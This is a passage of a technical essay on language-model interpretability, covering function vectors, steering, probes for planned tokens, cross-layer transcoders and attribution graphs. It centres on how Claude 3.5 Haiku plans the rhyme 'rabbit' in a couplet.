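where $A$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is a head's average output on that task. Todd and colleagues added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the share of right answers, averaged over six tasks that included opposites, capital cities and translation into French.

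| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages include only words that the model gets right when given ten proper examples. So for the largest model, one vector replaced most of what the examples contribute.

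Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but it wrote "tous les jours" when given the French vector.

A function vector raises the logits of likely answers to some extent, but that does not explain all of its effect. Applying the unembedding to the vector for capital cities gives Moscow, Bangkok and Paris near the top. But when Todd and colleagues built a vector that matched the top 100 tokens of the one for opposites, it got only 4.8% of answers right, against 48.2% for the original. Adding a function vector in the late layers also had little effect, so when it is added earlier, the layers in between must do something with it.

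This is better evidence that the model uses the vector than steering usually provides, because the vector consists of what particular heads add in normal runs. The test shows that these outputs are sufficient to restore the model's performance on the task, but not that the model fails without them. The tasks are also small, and nearly all of them have answers of about one word.

### From examples to instructions

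People who want a poem rarely give the model examples of requests and poems. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the shuffled examples with texts that gave no information about the task. When the prompt had no instruction, the resulting vectors raised the best models' accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

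The 20 attention heads with the largest effects for instructions were mostly different from the 20 with the largest effects for examples. The two sets shared only seven heads in the Llama models with 3 billion weights, and only four in those with 8 billion. Asking a model for capitals and showing it a few of them therefore lead to the same answer through partly different heads. So a circuit that someone finds for a poem prompted by example poems may not be the one that produces a poem when the prompt is "write a poem".

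Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, studied at what depth an instruction takes effect. One of their prompts listed "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", with an instruction to give the value of "glyph". They ran the model on this prompt but replaced the activations at the keyword "glyph" with those from a run where the instruction was to give the value of "fruit". Patching the early layers often changed the answer to "orange". In three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights, patching after a certain layer almost never did. By then, attention had presumably copied what the model needed to other positions. In the largest model, patching the last token of the prompt began to change answers shortly after that layer, though less often than patching the keyword had.

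This is also evidence of use, and it shows an instruction moving through the model. But every answer was one word long, so the model had to follow the instruction only once.

### Directions for format and length

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, looked at instructions that apply to a whole reply. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus an instruction, for instance to answer in JSON, a data format. For each pair they subtracted the residual stream at the last token without the instruction from the one with it. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $u$. On a new request without the instruction, they replaced the residual stream $x$ with

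$$x + (\bar{z} - x \cdot u)\,u$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average reading along $u$ when the instruction is present. This brings the reading to its usual value under the instruction and no further, so the steering is no stronger than what the model does by itself.

The experiments used four models with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights. When the prompt left out the format instruction, about 10% of replies happened to satisfy it without steering, and about 30% did with steering. When the prompt included the instruction, the models already obeyed it 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and steering clearly helped two of the four.

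To control length, they steered with a direction for brevity and chose its strength by hand. Asked for a film plot about dreams, fist fighting and a superpower, Phi-3 wrote 324 words with no steering, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. The 23-word plot was a single sentence that still included all three elements.

Adding the direction for "do not use this word" made the word more likely, apparently because the direction mostly captured which word the instruction mentioned. Stolfo and colleagues got the intended effect by computing a direction for including the word and subtracting it. Research on negation continues with *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), which tests whether function vectors for understanding negated sentences carry over to new ones.

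Stolfo and colleagues show that instructions leave a difference in the activations and that adding this difference changes the reply in the intended way. They did not test whether removing the direction makes the model stop obeying a format instruction, so their results leave open whether models use these directions when they follow written instructions. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some units in the outputs of attention become more active as a prompt gets more specific about length, and that scaling such units in the lower layers changes the length of the reply. *SAIF* (2025) looks for sparse-autoencoder features that play a similar role for other instructions.

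These results don't explain how an instruction continues to affect the output throughout a long reply. Stolfo and colleagues added their vector at every token position, partly because models tend to drift away from instructions as they write. In a normal run, the model could attend to the instruction on every pass, or rely on a summary of it at the end of the prompt. When writing a poem, it could also continue in verse because the first line or two are already verse, whatever the user asked for. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could block attention to the request after the first line and see whether the model still writes a poem.

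### Reading tokens that are still to come

Besides the task, activations can contain text the model has not yet written. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) took a single activation from GPT-J and tried to recover several of the tokens that followed. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City", and the question is whether the activation at "in" already contains "York".

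Training linear probes worked less well than another method, which replaced the residual stream at the end of an unrelated prompt with the one at "in" and let the model continue from there. The unrelated prompt was a sequence of ten vectors trained to bring out as much information about later tokens as possible.

For the token after next, this method matched GPT-J's own choice more than 48% of the time. The model also received the tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it was predicting "York". Pal and colleagues therefore compared the result with predictions from a table of the token that most often follows each token, which matched 20.1% of the time. The method worked best on activations from the middle layers, whereas information about the immediately following token was clearest in the last layer. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% in the least confident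 group of predictions to 95% in the most confident.

The experiment shows that GPT-J's activations contained information about "York", but not whether GPT-J used it in the original run, because Pal and colleagues intervened on a different prompt that they had optimised for the purpose. The tests also stopped at the fourth token ahead, and "rabbit" is the seventh token after the line break. In ordinary text, the signal seems to disappear at about that distance. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that linear probes for the token eight places ahead did about as well as guessing from token frequencies. This was the control for its experiments on couplets, where the rhyme makes looking ahead more useful. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that the distance depends on the task. Activations mostly reflected the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar,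 but reflected tokens further ahead in a problem that is easier to solve backwards.

### Preparing for later or leaving something useful behind

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two possible explanations for why activations would contain information about later tokens, when the model's output at each position predicts only the next one. One is pre-caching, where the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it is useless for the next one. The other is breadcrumbs, where whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones.

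Their test relies on how training works. Training changes each weight according to how it affects the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, the total effect is

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward a computation at one position for improving predictions at later ones. Wu and colleagues trained models without these terms and called the models myopic. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but its training didn't reward it for storing information there that is useful only at later positions. If it predicts much worse than a normal model, then pre-caching matters.

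The first experiment used a synthetic task that requires pre-caching. The model receives a sequence of random numbers, and the right output is sometimes the current number and sometimes a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model has trouble computing ten sines at once, but it can compute each sine as its number arrives and add them up later. In one version, normal training reduced the loss to 0.003, while myopic training reduced it only to 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

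The gap was much smaller on English text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of using earlier positions, and breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit at this size. In a second experiment, on models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

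Unlike the evidence from Pal and colleagues, this evidence concerns what training rewards on average, so it doesn't show that any particular piece of information is present or used. I don't think the small gap in GPT-2 is strong evidence against planning in poems. The texts were 64 tokens long and few can have been verse, so even a large benefit for rhymes would hardly affect the average. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. And a representation of "rabbit" at the line break could begin as a breadcrumb, because knowing how a line will end helps a little in choosing its first word, but it would still be a plan if the rest of the line depended on it.

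### What the end of a prompt reveals about the reply

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked much further ahead than a few tokens. They trained probes to predict properties of the whole reply from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and their base versions, and always had the model choose the most likely token.

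The properties included the length of the reply, the number of steps in the solution to a math problem, and the option the model would pick after explaining its reasons. The property closest to poetry was the choice of a story character. The prompt gave the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. For a story about a car named Dependable, one model introduced a chatty parrot. The probe had to predict which of the model's four most common animals would appear.

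All the probes beat chance, including when Dong and colleagues tested them on a different collection of prompts for the same task. Within a model family, larger models gave better results. For the animals, accuracy was high at the start of the reply, fell in the middle and rose again just before the animal appeared. The probes estimated the length of the models' replies far better than the models did when asked.

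Dong and colleagues call this planning, but their evidence shows only that the representations are present, and they leave open whether these influence what the model writes. A first sentence set by a pond makes a frog more likely than a parrot, so a probe could predict the animal well by detecting the pond, even if the model chooses the animal only when it reaches that word. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear ones, which makes their accuracy harder to interpret. The training data also included activations from partway through replies, some of them only several tokens before the animal, but the high accuracy at the very start of the reply suggests that closeness to the animal doesn't fully explain the result.

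### "Write a poem"

A bare request for a poem leaves even more open than the animal story, because the model has to choose a subject, a form and a first line. A non-exhaustive search for work published up to December 2026 found no study that traces how a model makes any of these choices from the request alone.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tend to write four-line stanzas of rhymed, roughly iambic lines, sometimes even when the prompt asks for something else. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) collected 1.13 million poems from 16 open-weight models and gives an example in which models from two families begin a poem with almost the same phrase. Its prompts name both the form and the subject, so the similarity is in choices the prompts left open. Models evidently have strong habits, but neither study examines their internals to find where those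 habits take effect.

Dong and colleagues' method of probing the end of the prompt would need changes to work for the poem. The activations at the end of "write a poem" are the same every time, so a probe cannot use them to tell whether a particular run will produce a poem about the sea or about autumn. At most they determine how likely each subject is. The subject of a particular poem also depends on which tokens the program randomly picks, and the first few words may decide it. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by using many different prompts and no randomness. They suggest that probes could learn to predict how often each outcome occurs over repeated replies. One could also collect many poems from the same request, find the earliest token at which a probe can tell their subjects apart, and patch the activations there.

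The experiments on rhyme start after all these choices have been made. Lindsey and colleagues supplied the line about the carrot, and Maar and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,050 first lines for other models to complete. Ma and Rui also gave their models first lines written by Claude. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) includes a prompt from September 2026 that supplies three lines of verse and leaves only the fourth to the model. Supplying the opening lets researchers know in advance which sound the model has to match and at which token a plan might appear, but it also means they can study only how the model writes the second line or later ones.

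## March 2025: how circuit tracing explains one token

Probes, patches and function vectors each deal with one place in a network at a time. To explain a word, we also need to know which activations at one place produce which activations at the next, all the way from the prompt to the logits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding these connections and tests it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the companion paper, which contains the rabbit couplet.

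The method produces an attribution graph for one prompt and one next token. Most of the graph's nodes are features, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output. Making a graph requires a trained substitute for the model's MLPs, simplifications that hold only for a single prompt, and a lot of manual interpretation.

### Transcoders, and why their features cross layers

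A transcoder has nearly the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, rather than to reconstruct the activations it reads. After training, it can replace the MLP, with a few active features in place of thousands of neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. It has a set of features for every layer of the model. At layer $\ell$, an encoder matrix reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and computes how active each feature is:

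$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone. The features then help to rebuild the MLP output at their own layer and at every later one. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all the features up to that layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

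A feature at layer 3 of an 18-layer model has one decoder vector for the MLP output at layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on up to layer 18. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \qquad\quad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term is the squared error against the real MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$. The second keeps the number of active features low. The researcher chooses the constants $\lambda$ and $c$, and $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the vector made by concatenating all of one feature's decoder vectors. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a clearly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the loss however strong it is, so the second term roughly counts active features. Because this term includes the length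 of the decoder vectors, training can't reduce it just by making activations smaller and the vectors longer. Cunningham and colleagues had prevented this by fixing the length.

The CLT lets features write to all later layers because models repeat the same information across layers. In many models the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, and each layer rescales it before using it, so older information shrinks relative to newer information unless later layers strengthen it again. With a separate transcoder for each layer, this produces a string of near-identical features that activate one another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1. The sparsity loss encourages this because one feature that writes to ten layers adds at most $\lambda$ to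 the loss, while ten features could add ten times as much.

The shorter paths make graphs easier to read. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But if the model does go through the seven steps, the CLT's graph doesn't show them.

| Largest CLT for each model | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
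| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active at one token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Tokens of training text | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

Training a CLT takes a lot of compute, because every feature needs a decoder vector for each later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on a single high-end Nvidia chip, the H100. For the 9-billion-weight version and 5 million features, they estimate 3,844 hours.

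### The replacement model

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's estimates gives a replacement model, which uses features to do the MLPs' work but keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues ran it on short pieces of text and checked how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the tokens matched 50% of the time.

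The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with a probability below 80%, to leave out trivial cases. The 50% therefore doesn't apply to ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. Still, a substitute that predicts a different word half the time on the harder tokens in the test is a poor basis for explaining any particular word. Small errors at one layer alter the input to the next, so the CLT has to work on activations unlike those it was trained on.

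For this reason the graphs come from a corrected version, the local replacement model, which applies to one prompt only. The researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records the difference between each real MLP output and the CLT's estimate:

$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + \varepsilon^{\ell}$$

The local replacement model adds these errors $\varepsilon^{\ell}$ back in as constants, one for each layer and token position. It also reuses the attention shares from the original run and the numbers by which the model divided the residual stream to rescale it. On this prompt, all its activations and logits then match the original model's exactly.

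The local replacement model is built to match the original model exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models go through the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

### From features to edges

With these numbers fixed, nothing between one feature and the next is nonlinear. An attention head normally computes its shares from the residual stream, but with the shares $A_{ij}$ held constant, it just multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds them up. Rescaling becomes division by a constant. The MLPs' nonlinear function has gone, because features now supply the MLP outputs. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. (The price of fixing the attention shares is that a graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why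 the model attended there.)

Consider a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer at the same position. If $s$ has activation $a_s$ and decoder vectors $d_s^{\ell}$, it adds $a_s d_s^{\ell}$ to the residual stream at each layer $\ell$ from its own layer $\ell_s$ onwards. The target computes its input by multiplying the residual stream at its layer $\ell_t$ by its encoder vector $r_t$. Leaving aside the constant from rescaling, and any detour through attention, the source's share of that input is

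$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} r_t \cdot d_s^{\ell}$$

This is the weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$: the activation of the source times the strength of the connection. If the source is at an earlier position, its vectors first have to pass through attention. Each $d_s^{\ell}$ is then multiplied by a matrix $J^{\ell}$ that combines all the routes through attention heads and the residual stream:

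$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} r_t^{T} J^{\ell} d_s^{\ell}$$

Besides active features, a graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, for the errors, and for the most likely next tokens. Token vectors and errors contribute to features and logits in the same way as features do, with no activation to multiply by. The full input to a feature, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

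$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

A single backward pass through the frozen model gives all the edges into one target. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and no one can interpret them, so any path that leads back to an error node stops there.

Here is a small piece of a graph with invented numbers. The model is about to name the capital of Texas, and a feature that promotes "Austin" receives input from two sources.

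| Edge | Source activation | Connection weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" → "say Austin" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "say a capital" → "say Austin" | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "say Austin" → logit of "Austin" | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| "Texas" → logit of "Austin" | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "say a capital" → logit of "Austin" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two sources give "say Austin" an input of 2 + 3 = 5. Suppose its threshold is 3.5. The input is above the threshold, so the feature's activation is 5, and the logit receives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

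If we remove "Texas", the input to "say Austin" falls to 3, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off. The logit drops by 5, leaving only the 1 that comes directly from "say a capital". From the edges alone, we would have expected a drop of 2.6, which is 1 for the direct edge from "Texas" plus two fifths of the 4 that passes through "say Austin". The edges divide up the activity in the original run, so we have to calculate again to find out what would happen without one of the sources.

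### Pruning and grouping

If 235 features are active at each token, a text as long as the couplet has about 5,000 active features, and there can be millions of edges between them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the nodes that affect the output least.

They first replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the total of all the edges into the same node. Each node's incoming edges then add up to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

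$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

In the invented graph, "say Austin" supplies 4 of the 6 units that reach the logit, so its influence is 0.67. "Texas" supplies one sixth of the logit's input directly and two fifths of the input to "say Austin", so its influence is 0.17 + 0.67 × 0.4 ≈ 0.43. If a graph includes several possible next tokens, the calculation weights them by their probabilities. The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, with a threshold of about 98%.

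Pruning usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The threshold is arbitrary. For a prompt with an invented acronym, the usual threshold left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

People then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. They also group features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here and all three have positive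 edges to the same later features.

Grouping also makes up for features that are narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a real "say during" feature would be, but found none. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Labels can also be wrong, even in arithmetic, where a feature's behaviour can be checked on every possible sum. From text examples alone, they thought that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was for any sum ending in 5.

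So the neat diagrams in the two papers partly reflect the judgment of the people who drew them. Lindsey and colleagues choose their labels and groups before they measure the effects of any intervention, which reduces the risk of adjusting a diagram to fit the results.

### Testing a graph in the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so its steps are hypotheses about the original. To test one, the experimenter changes a group of features in the original model:

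1. Run the model on the prompt and record the feature activations, the MLP outputs and the attention shares.
2. Choose a new value for each feature in the group, such as zero, or the old value times −1.
3. For a chosen range of layers, change the recorded MLP outputs by the amount that the features' decoder vectors imply.
4. Run the model on from the last layer in the range, with the attention shares held fixed, and see what happens to the other features and to the output.

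If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, suppressing A will nearly always reduce B, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. Suppose the graph also has B activating C, and C promoting some word. Suppressing A may not reduce C or the word's probability, because those effects depend on the model's own MLPs passing the change on. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the model's output as the most important check.

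Ameisen and colleagues tested how well graphs predict such changes in general by removing every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

Setting a feature to zero often doesn't change the output much, so experimenters commonly set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature for "say a word with A in second place" hardly affected the answer, and a visible change required a factor of −5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. These choices make a positive result easier to get, and they make the tests better at showing the direction of an effect than its normal size.

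### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have produced this output by working out the state first and then the capital, or by using a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned from its training text.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and features that promote naming a capital together activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct positive connections to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to use the two-step route and the direct route at once.

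Suppressing each group had the effects the graph predicted. Suppressing the Dallas features made the Texas features less active but left the features for naming a capital about the same. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital and barely changed those for Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the middle step by replacing it. They made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found California features where the first graph had Texas features. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model output "Sacramento". The shortcut from Dallas cannot explain this, since the prompt still contained Dallas and didn't mention California. The later layers must be able to produce a state's capital from these features.

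*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exchange on Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. Multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their value in the Oakland run lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9% and made "Sacramento" the most likely answer, at 30%. In a similar demonstration, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) suppressed the Texas features without adding anything and got "Albany", the capital of New York.

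A factor of 10 is far outside the normal range, so the exchange alone would show only that the model can respond to these features, as ordinary steering does. The case is stronger because the same features were active in the unaltered run, and suppressing them stopped the model from identifying the state. It is harder to say how much of the answer normally depends on these features and how much on the shortcut.

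Circuit tracing explains other cases less well. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one route that worked out the last digit and another that estimated the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added the 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two separate routes are well supported, since interfering with the last digit left the size estimate mostly intact, but the graph can't predict the exact wrong answers.

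### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues judge that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples all come from these successes, and even in those, they say, the graph captures only a small part of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason circuit tracing can fail. When the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back through features to the words of the prompt. The rest started in error nodes. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, they could trace only 37%. Error nodes are a bigger problem with unusual text. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters and the model refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and they could not trace where the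 refusal came from.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the output. When Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, the graph omits the features that would have made Claude decline if the name were unfamiliar, unless someone adds them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt about Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". A researcher who wanted to know why a model wrote a poem instead of refusing would likewise need a similar prompt that the model refuses.

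An attribution graph describes a single prompt, but a good explanation of "rabbit" should apply to other first lines too. Part of each connection is the same for every prompt. When two features are at the same position, the sum of $r_t \cdot d_s^{\ell}$ depends only on the CLT's weights, so one could in principle draw a single map for all prompts. But millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs that are never active together have large connection weights by accident. For example, many of the strongest connections for a feature that promotes the names of games were to features with no clear relation to games.

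Ameisen and colleagues got a more sensible list by adjusting each weight $V_{ij}$, from feature $i$ to feature $j$, for how often and how strongly the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{adjusted} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. If one feature reliably stops another from activating, the two are never active together, so the formula misses their connection and gives it a weight of zero. The formula also leaves out everything that passes through attention. A map of this kind worked well for adding two-digit numbers, where few features are involved and a person can check each one against every sum. For most other behaviour, the connections remained hard to interpret.

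### One graph for each token

An attribution graph starts from a chosen output token and works backwards. The graph for "rabbit" traces back to the 22 tokens before it and takes them all as given, including the six that the model wrote. It can show how "starving" contributed to "rabbit", but not why the model wrote "starving". Explaining "starving" requires another graph, and explaining the whole second line requires seven, one for each token.

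According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced reader can spot the key mechanisms in a successful graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, with more time needed for the tests. At that rate, explaining a 140-token sonnet would take at least a month of full-time work, even if every graph were successful, and would produce 140 separate graphs. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine several circuits into one account of a task. For a poem, the most promising link between graphs is a feature at an early position that appears in several of them, because every later token can draw on the same activations.

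What the graph explains also depends on the chosen output. A graph normally traces everything that raises the logit of "rabbit", but the software by Hanna and colleagues can instead trace the difference between the logits of "rabbit" and "habit". Neither kind of graph covers how a token is then picked from the probabilities.

### Tools for circuit tracing

Anthropic released open-source tools for the method in May 2025. Two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the main library, *circuit-tracer*, which computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users change features to test them. By November 2025 it could handle models with up to 14 billion weights. Users need transcoders for the model they want to study. Hanna and colleagues list per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, but cross-layer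 transcoders (CLTs) for only two models, with about 1 and 2 billion weights.

People who don't program can make graphs on the website Neuronpedia. Lin announced in August 2025 that users could also suppress or strengthen features there and make graphs for Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. Prompts for that model could be at most 64 tokens long, enough for a couplet but not a sonnet. In the same month, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, in which researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, repeated and extended the original work. Lin reports that four of the teams had split up the building and comparing of eleven types of transcoder.

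Training a new CLT has also become easier. EleutherAI published a library designed for people with few GPUs, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) combines training with automatic labelling, attribution graphs and a visual interface. Neuronpedia also lists Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the newer Gemma 3 models. In 2026 the site added a circuit tracer from OpenMOSS that includes attention in its graphs. All of these tools need a model's weights, so researchers outside Anthropic can trace a rhyme in Gemma or Qwen but cannot make new graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

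## March 2025: tracing the rhyme "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When Lindsey and colleagues traced the couplet about the carrot, they expected to show that the model does not plan ahead, according to Anthropic's summary. The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a man grabs a carrot. They guessed that the model would write most of the line without much planning for its ending and meet both requirements at the last word. One group of features would raise the logits of words with the right sound, another would raise the logits of words that fit the story, and "rabbit" would have the highest logit because both groups raised it. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* also reports that they expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

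If the model improvised the rhyme, its attribution graph would have two separate paths that meet at "starving", the last position before the rhyme. One would carry the sound from "it" and the other the meaning from words like "carrot" and "hunger", so the model would not need to represent "rabbit" at the line break.

### The path to "rabbit"

The graph for "rabbit" contained an important group of features at the line break, where the model had not yet written any of the second line. The main path has four steps:

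1. Features at "it" activate features at the line break for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. These rhyme features activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit", also at the line break.
3. The features for these candidate words contribute to features at "starving" that promote saying "rabbit".
4. The features at "starving" raise the logit of "rabbit".

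At the line break, the model has at least two possible endings active at once and has not selected one. Lindsey and colleagues think the model represents alternative plans this way, but they doubt that a fixed set of word features could represent more complex plans.

The full graph is more complicated than these four steps. Other groups of features promote words by their earlier sounds, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". One feature in a late layer is typically active just before the word "rabbit", but it lowers the logit of "rabbit" and raises those of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar feature for "Austin" in the graph about Dallas. They suspect that such features regulate how confident the model is in its next token, but they are not sure.

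The path explains the sound of "rabbit" better than its meaning. Anthropic describes the candidates as on-topic words, but Lindsey and colleagues do not describe a path from "carrot" to the "rabbit" features, and none of their reported experiments replaces "carrot" with another word. Their account therefore does not explain why the model preferred "rabbit" to "habit".

The candidate features are also ordinary word features, not ones specific to planning. In another poem, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for "green" that is active on that word in all sorts of text, even when it is misspelled. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that the features for planned words in Qwen3 models represent the words themselves. Such a feature becomes part of a plan only because it is active several tokens before the word appears.

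Although "rabbit" is already active at the line break, the model writes "His" next. Something must keep the model from writing "rabbit" for six tokens and then allow it at the seventh, but Lindsey and colleagues do not explain what. Attention may be responsible, since later positions have to get the candidates from the line break. However, attribution graphs cannot show why the model attends there at one moment and not at another.

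Lindsey and colleagues have often seen models store important information at line breaks and punctuation marks, which makes the line break a less surprising place for a plan. After a harmful request, for instance, features that represent the harm are often active at the line breaks before the model's reply. They also cite other researchers who found that models rely on information about sentiment stored at commas and about dates stored at full stops. The plan in the poem is unusually confined, though. In many of their graphs, the same feature is active at several neighbouring tokens, but the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break.

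### Changing the last word but not the rest of the line

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. In their first experiments, they gave the model the line up to "His hunger was like a starving", altered features at the line break before it, and measured the probabilities of different last words. They suppressed the features for the planned words and for the rhyme sound, and injected features for other words and sounds. These changes strongly affected which word the model was likely to write last.

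The rest of the line stayed the same in these experiments, so a change at the line break could not affect the last word by changing the words in between. The effect had to pass through the activations, from the line break to "starving", as the graph predicted.

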